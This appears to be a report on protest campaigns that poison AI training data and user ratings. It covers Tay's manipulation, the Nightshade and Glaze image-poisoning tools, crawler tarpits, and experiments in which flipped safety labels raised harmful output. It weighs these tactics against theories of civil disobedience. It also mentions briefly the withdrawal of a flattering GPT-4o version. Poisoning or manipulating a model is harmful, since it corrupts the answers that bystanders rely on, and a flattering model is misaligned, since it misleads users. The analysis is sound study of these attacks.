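Campaigners sometimes have more influence when a system responds to users immediately. Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users.

Tay is the clearest case in which hostile users drove a company to withdraw a chatbot, but it is a poor model for false ratings. Users manipulated Tay through conversation rather than ratings, and produced some of its worst messages by telling it to repeat their words. Everyone could also see the results immediately, whereas people who give false ratings cannot see what their ratings do. The attack also did not stop Microsoft from making chatbots, and the company released another, Zo, later the same year.

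Artists have used two tools from the University of Chicago, Glaze (2023) and Nightshade (2024). Both alter a picture in ways that people hardly notice but that mislead a model trained on it. Glaze is meant to stop a model from imitating the artist's style. Nightshade is meant to teach the model wrong associations, so that a request for one thing produces a picture of another. According to research summarised by Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt how the image model Stable Diffusion XL responds to a chosen prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

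Later tests, however, found that such protections weaken when the people training a model adapt their methods, or even just process the pictures in simple ways first. Artists cannot update pictures that a company has already copied, so a protection that works when an artist publishes a picture may fail a year later. Users have noticed the problem, and Zhang and colleagues found scepticism in more than three quarters of the Reddit threads about either tool.

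Glaze has a more modest aim than Poison Fountain. An artist who uses it succeeds if a model fails to copy their style, even if the model is otherwise no worse. The number of downloads shows that many artists wanted this protection, but not how many altered pictures any company trained on.

### What vendors have paid and conceded

The clearest measured effect of these campaigns is to waste crawlers' requests. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of the Iocaine tarpit and into an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests. A company can limit this waste by making its crawler stop sooner. Iocaine's pages are also unlikely to affect a model, since at most 3.8 per cent of them passed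 any of the three text filters.

In the rabies case, DuckDuckGo had to correct the answer and faced embarrassing publicity. But it uses other companies' models, so neither the correction nor the publicity fell directly on the companies that trained them. DuckDuckGo was also an odd victim for an anti-AI campaign, because it had been promoting an AI-free version of its search engine. Dellinger reports that its app installations had risen by 30 per cent as people looked for an alternative to Google's AI search.

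Reddit has also spent money on the problem. A spokesperson told Gray that the company had expanded its use of AI to detect coordinated false behaviour, and that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. That total covers all kinds of spam and manipulation, so we can't tell from it how much r/poisonai cost Reddit.

Website owners have withheld far more material than Poison Fountain is known to have placed in the archive. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues also cite research on C4, a large dataset of web text, which found that more than 28 per cent of its most important and actively maintained sources became completely closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. Blocking does not require owners to publish anything false, but it works only if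 crawlers obey the owners' rules or cannot get around them.

Neither Poison Fountain nor r/poisonai is known to have won a concession, and it is hard to say what a concession to either would be. The boycott campaign QuitGPT, by contrast, told OpenAI what would end the boycott. Poison Fountain aims to damage machine intelligence itself, so a vendor could satisfy it only by giving up its business. The members of r/poisonai mostly want to make AI look foolish, and a vendor can frustrate them by correcting the model's answers.

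AI companies may also tolerate some poisoned data. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University whom Gray interviewed, considers the attacks quite effective at influencing AI systems' output on a topic. But he expects AI companies to keep using Reddit because they are running short of human-written text and the rest of the site is still valuable.

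## Who is harmed, and whether protest can justify it

If false feedback works, the vendor trains a worse model and the people who use it get worse answers. The vendor is harmed only later, when customers complain or leave. The protest therefore usually puts pressure on the vendor by harming bystanders, which is harder to excuse than harming them by accident.

### Who pays when it works

A vendor can recover quickly from obvious damage, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Until the vendor fixes the model, paying customers get less for the same price. A subscriber can cancel, but a company that has built its own product on the model may need months to switch. Even if that company kept its own conversations out of training, it may still receive a model trained on other people's false ratings.

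People who ask chatbots about their health risk more serious harm. In a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, about one in six adults said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month. A doctor may spot a slightly wrong answer about a drug, but someone who asked a chatbot because they couldn't afford a doctor probably won't. Blind people who use Be My Eyes, an app that relies on OpenAI's models to describe photographs, can't look at a medicine label to check whether the app described it correctly.

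Saboteurs who reward bad answers may also weaken a model's safeguards. When Wang and colleagues reversed randomly chosen safety labels, the share of harmful answers nearly doubled. In a real chatbot, a change like that could hurt a teenager in crisis, or a victim whose stalker gets help from the model. That victim may never have used a chatbot, so avoiding chatbots would not protect them.

No one is publicly known to have been harmed by protesters' ratings. The risk is inferred from how training works, and its size depends on the vendor's filters and tests. Those tests would probably catch a general decline in the model's quality before release, but are less likely to catch a falsehood about a rare subject. The longest-lasting damage is therefore the kind few people notice, so it puts little pressure on the vendor.

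### Who pays when it fails

A failed protest can still harm other users. A vendor that suspects sabotage may discount sincere complaints along with the false ones. If it replaces user ratings with paid annotators, users lose one of their few ways to influence the model. Each failed attempt probably does very little harm, but it has no benefit to outweigh it.

### Data poisoning as civil disobedience

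Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University made the best-known case for the tactic in an April 2026 article, which Stuff republished. They describe data poisoning as a modern version of older sabotage, such as farm workers breaking machinery, and compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus in Alabama. They argue that people may sometimes break the law when lawful practices cause serious injustice, and that data poisoning "may constitute ethical civil disobedience" if AI companies operate with the state's approval in ways that damage people's privacy, copyright, work, education or safety.

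Tanner and colleagues discuss poisoned text and pictures, and don't mention ratings. The main difficulty, which they raise themselves, is that people trust AI systems too much and may keep using a damaged model, so the poisoning would then add to the harms it was meant to resist. This undermines a common hope among protesters that a bad enough chatbot will drive its users away. TechRadar also warned of "a huge risk of collateral damage" in its headline about the movement to poison web data.

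The comparison with Parks also supports open disobedience and boycotts better than it supports false feedback. She broke the rule openly, and the police arrested her. Black residents then boycotted the buses for 13 months rather than sabotaging them.

### Rawls's conditions

Tanner and colleagues quote the American philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience one of the "stabilising devices" of a constitutional system. But Rawls set strict conditions for it. In a passage of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), reproduced as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious political act that breaks the law, usually to change a law or government policy. It must appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Protesters must accept the legal consequences and should normally turn to it only when the injustice is serious and ordinary appeals have failed.

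False ratings are non-violent in that they injure nobody directly. They can also be conscientious, since many opponents of AI are sincere. But Rawls ruled out protests based solely on the interests of one person or group, so illustrators who only want to protect their own income would not meet his conditions. It is uncertain whether a false rating breaks any law. If it doesn't, it isn't civil disobedience, though Rawls's conditions can still help us judge whether a protest treats other people fairly.

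Rawls was writing about disobedience towards a government, but AI vendors are private companies. Other philosophers have extended the idea to private targets such as banks, health insurers and universities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*.

Rawls's condition about injustice is harder to satisfy. He had in mind clear violations of basic liberties or equal opportunity, such as denying a minority the vote. He thought people should normally leave economic grievances to ordinary politics, because deciding whether an economic policy is unjust takes a great deal of evidence and judgement. Most complaints about lost jobs and unpaid ratings are economic grievances of this kind. Complaints about privacy may fit his condition better. The Monash researchers' list of harms, which includes mass unemployment and the loss of human creativity, goes well beyond what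 Rawls's theory would cover. Critics of Rawls consider the theory too narrow, since it also leaves out the treatment of animals and much climate protest.

Rawls thought protesters had done enough to try legal means once past appeals had shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". They did not have to exhaust every legal option, which would be impossible because one can always make another speech. Opponents of AI would struggle to show that the majority is immovable or apathetic while lawsuits, boycotts and campaigns for new laws are still under way.

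Secret false ratings clearly fail the publicity condition. Rawls wanted protesters to act openly and give fair notice, partly because openness makes the protest a form of public speech and partly because it is evidence of sincerity. A secret thumbs-down makes no appeal to the public. Even a vendor employee who sees it can't distinguish it from a prank, an accidental click or a competitor's sabotage.

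### Can an announced campaign qualify?

A group could protest publicly by announcing its campaign, naming its members and accepting that the vendor may close their accounts. However, the vendor could then remove the members' ratings before training.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Rawls raised this problem with other protests, objecting that activists who announce that they will trespass on a military base merely help the authorities keep them out. Some philosophers therefore think it is enough to claim responsibility afterwards. Timing matters more with false ratings than with trespass. If protesters reveal their false ratings before training, the vendor can delete the ratings. If they wait until the new model is in use, people may already have relied on its answers. Openness therefore protects bystanders mainly when it stops the sabotage from working.

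An announced campaign might still succeed by attracting publicity, as a petition does. But Rawls wrote that civil disobedience, though it may warn and admonish, "is not itself a threat", and a group that promises to spoil a model until the vendor gives in is making a threat. Many activists and philosophers would reject this restriction. Martin Luther King, for example, wrote in 1968 that appeals to conscience also needed "constructive coercive power". A boycott uses such power too, by costing a company money until it gives way.

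Rawls also wanted groups with similar grievances to coordinate so that they do not undermine each other. He was concerned about the overall level of disorder, but his advice is also practical here, because separate groups that altered the same data sometimes ruined each other's plans in simulations by Karan and colleagues.

### Delmas's defence of uncivil disobedience

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that people have a duty to resist injustice and may sometimes do so in ways that Rawls would not call civil. Her broader category, principled disobedience, covers any illegal resistance with a moral or political motive. It includes covert, anonymous, disruptive or deliberately offensive acts, and the target may be a corporation.

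In a 2019 NU Political Review interview, *All About Incivility*, Delmas acknowledged that many theorists value willingness to accept punishment as a sign of sincerity. But she thought judging every movement by such standards often discourages dissent altogether.

Delmas (2021), in *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society*, answers the objection that these tactics turn the public against a cause. She points out that the research behind this objection mostly concerns violence and provides no evidence about secrecy. Americans did not start to sympathise with President Nixon because the newspaper informant known as Deep Throat hid his name. Those who use these tactics may also not be trying to persuade the public. People who secretly shelter migrants, for example, want to keep them safe, whether or not the public approves.

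On this view, a secret false rating isn't wrong merely because it is secret. But according to Northeastern University's summary of Delmas's *A Duty to Resist*, "principle alone does not justify lawbreaking". Delmas holds that protesters should respect other people's interests and generally choose the least harmful course that can achieve their aim.

Delmas (2018), in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?*, applies this approach to politically motivated hacking. In Operation Payback, the hacker collective Anonymous flooded the websites of companies that had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. Delmas thinks this could be justified because it was clearly a protest, destroyed no data and did not risk harming anyone. She condemns Anonymous for publishing the home address of a police officer it accused of shooting an unarmed teenager. The group had named the wrong man, but she would have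 objected even if it had named the right one, because of the danger to him and his family.

She thinks a harmless stunt is justified as long as its political or artistic value outweighs its minor drawbacks. One example is the fake Lufthansa website that activists made to advertise a "Deportation Class".

False ratings are harder to defend than the acts Delmas defends, because they are meant to corrupt data and, if they work, may put innocent people at risk. Sheltering a migrant also helps that person directly even if the law never changes, whereas marking a good answer as bad does nothing for a writer whose books the vendor used without permission unless the vendor later changes its policy. Delmas's theory removes the objection to secrecy, but protesters must still choose the least harmful effective course, and they can instead refuse to rate, cancel their subscriptions or publish the model's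 real mistakes.

She does give protesters one useful argument about those alternatives. The internet has no equivalent of the public street outside a company's headquarters, so complaining on a personal blog is like shouting in one's own living room. But a secret rating reaches even fewer people than a blog.

Edyvane and Kulenovic, in *Disruptive Disobedience* (2017), are stricter about secrecy. They think people in a democracy may covertly disrupt a practice that shuts them out of things full citizenship requires, such as education, health services or public spaces. Such people may have the right to protest but still be ignored. They aim to make the exclusion unworkable, so they don't need to address the public. But hackers who could have organised a boycott or a demonstration cannot justify secrecy by saying they feared punishment.

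Most chatbot users have those public options. The theory might apply to people who can reach a benefits office only through a chatbot that doesn't understand their language, if officials have ignored their complaints. But false ratings would be a strange remedy for them, because they might make the chatbot worse and would not restore access to a human.

### Critics who deny that it is resistance

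In *AI poisoning*, a reply to the Monash article, the Polish critic Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning is a form of resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Tools such as Glaze protect only the artists who know about and use them, and are fairly easy to bypass. Hijacking a chatbot's instructions harms only one user or system, and the vendor then improves its security. Neither attack reduces the quality and efficiency that make AI a threat to creative workers.

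He thinks an adequate attack would have to be universal and make AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes. That standard is too demanding for protest in general, since a strike can win better pay without making a factory useless. But it does expose a dilemma for people who want to destroy commercial AI, because attacking trivial uses does little to stop the technology and attacking critical uses endangers the people who depend on them.

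Secret saboteurs risk little, which is another reason to doubt that their sabotage belongs in the tradition of civil disobedience. Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, defends non-violent climate activists partly because they are willing to be seen and to bear the risks of acting on their convictions. A person who secretly presses thumbs-down at home may be just as sincere, but other people have no evidence of that sincerity.

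Data poisoning can be easier to defend when it affects only wrongdoers. One example in the Monash article is Silverer, a tool that alters people's pictures to make them harder to misuse with AI. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes how it could hinder criminals who make deepfakes or images of child abuse. Anyone who tries to misuse an altered picture gets a bad result, but everyone else can still look at it. The effects of false ratings are not limited to wrongdoers, because everyone receives the same model.

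### Three cases

Four tests help to compare particular protests. A protest should be necessary, meaning that no less harmful method would achieve its aim, and proportionate, meaning that its expected good outweighs the harm. It should also have a reasonable chance of success and direct the harm at those responsible for the injustice.

A single user who gives every answer a low rating will almost certainly hurt nobody, because their ratings are a tiny share of the total and lower the scores of good and bad answers alike. This protest is proportionate only because it has almost no effect. It fails the test of necessity because it does not advance any goal.

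A protest can be justified even if it is unlikely to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who hug trees to delay loggers. They may lose in the end, but they keep the forest standing a little longer. An isolated user who gives false feedback delays nothing, and the protest has little value as expression because no one else knows about it. The false feedback is a minor dishonesty with little to justify it, and it would be worse if the user had reason to think that thousands of others were doing the same.

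Suppose a group wants to prove that chatbots are unreliable, so it rewards answers that recommend a dangerous combination of drugs. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, planted falsehoods rarely appeared when the researchers asked open questions, so the group would probably fail. But the low odds don't help to justify the plan, because they reduce the expected benefit as well as the expected harm. The group can prove its point only if the chatbot gives somebody the dangerous advice.

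An example with invented figures shows who would be at risk. Suppose a million people a month ask an AI about a common painkiller. Many honest users rate the answers, so the false claim appears in only 0.1 per cent of them and reaches 1,000 people. Another 1,000 people ask about a drug for a rare disease. Few honest users rate those answers, so the claim appears in half of them and reaches 500 people. If one in ten of the people reached acts on the claim, that is 100 of the million who asked about the painkiller and 50 of the 1,000 who asked about the drug for the rare disease.

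The rare disease would be a much easier target for the group, but its patients have fewer websites and fellow patients to consult if an answer seems odd. The vendor would lose almost nothing until someone discovered the mistake. The plan also fails the test of necessity, because the group could embarrass the vendor just as much by publishing dangerous answers that the chatbot already gives. Warning the vendor would not justify the plan, because patients might not hear the warning. None of the theories discussed here supports a plan like this.

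Suppose a group of writers objects to a chatbot imitating living authors. They ask the vendor to let authors opt out, and the vendor refuses. The writers then protest openly. They publish their names and their demand, mark down every imitation of a living author, rate everything else honestly, and promise to stop when the vendor agrees.

If the writers succeed, some users lose an amusing or convenient feature, but nobody gets dangerous advice. The harm is small and closely connected to the complaint. The writers tried a normal appeal first, although they might need to explain why a boycott or a lawsuit would not be enough. They have a modest chance of changing the model, because the vendor can exclude their ratings and other users may enjoy the imitations. But the campaign could show the vendor and the public how many users object.

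This campaign is much easier to defend, partly because it may involve no false feedback. A writer who marks down such imitations because they believe them wrong is judging them sincerely. The ratings become false if members also mark down imitations they find acceptable, or report well-researched answers as inaccurate to increase the pressure. This might give the group some influence, but it would remove the strongest part of its defence.

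Openness alone does not make such a campaign acceptable. Another group could just as openly give a low rating to every answer in which a chatbot refuses to describe methods of suicide. If that group succeeded, it would put vulnerable people at risk, even if its members were sincere and stated their demand politely.

### Strikes hurt bystanders too

Defenders of sabotage can object that society accepts other protests that hurt innocent people. Train strikes strand passengers, and teachers' strikes make children miss lessons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar point about the distinction between violent and non-violent protest. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a lawful strike by ambulance workers may do more serious harm than minor vandalism. If such a strike can be justified, it seems odd to condemn a few false ratings because they might make a chatbot slightly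 worse.

The usual reply is that a striker withdraws help, whereas a saboteur supplies something false that other people will trust. When pharmacists strike, patients find the door locked and can look for another pharmacy. If pharmacists instead mislabel the bottles, patients go home believing they have the right medicine. Strikers can also announce the date and keep an emergency service running. People who secretly give false ratings can't do either, because they don't know which answers will get worse or who will read them.

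Raters who give false feedback in the hope that the vendor will pass on the error are partly responsible when it does. A defender might answer that they only tell the vendor that an answer is bad, and that the vendor decides whether to believe them, trains the model and offers it to the public. The vendor certainly shares the responsibility, especially if it trains on unchecked ratings and then encourages people to ask about their health.

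The distinction between withdrawing help and supplying falsehoods has limits as well. A patient who dies because no ambulance came is no better off than one who dies because of a wrong label, so a strike that is sure to kill people can be worse than a falsehood that is unlikely to fool anyone. Public-sector strikes also put pressure on employers partly by causing hardship for the public. Not all successful false feedback misleads people, either. If it made a chatbot ramble, users would notice and could go elsewhere, as they do when a strike closes a shop. The distinction is therefore most convincing as an argument against hidden errors on subjects where mistakes are dangerous, and much weaker against a visible decline in trivial uses.

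### Disagreements that facts cannot settle

Suppose everyone agreed on the facts of a future campaign. Its members would secretly give false ratings, making a chatbot slightly worse at drafting emails for a month. Nobody would be injured, and the vendor would agree to ask writers for permission before using their work. Suppose also that no honest protest would have persuaded the vendor.

Followers of Rawls would still refuse to call the campaign civil disobedience, because it was secret. They might accept it as a more militant kind of resistance, but Rawls associated such resistance with people who think the political system itself is deeply unjust. Followers of Delmas could accept the campaign if they thought using the writers' work without permission was a serious enough injustice. Edyvane and Kulenovic's theory would support it only if that use excluded writers from something they needed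 as citizens, which would be hard to show. Someone who thinks lying is wrong even when it brings good results would reject the campaign, although every fact favours the protesters.

Now suppose that one of the chatbot's users would also be seriously hurt by a bad answer. People who judge actions by their results would weigh that injury against the benefit to thousands of writers. Others would say that protesters may not endanger a stranger who has neither wronged them nor agreed to the risk. They might still permit an ambulance strike with the same expected harm, because they think it is worse to mislead people than to stop helping them.

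The deepest disagreement is about whether making a chatbot worse harms its users. Some opponents of AI believe that chatbots make people lonelier, less capable and more dependent on a few companies. They think worse answers could help users by persuading them to leave. Researchers could study how many people would leave and how many would keep trusting the bad answers. But even if far more people left, many users would object that a stranger had no right to make that choice for them by secretly spoiling something they had chosen to use.
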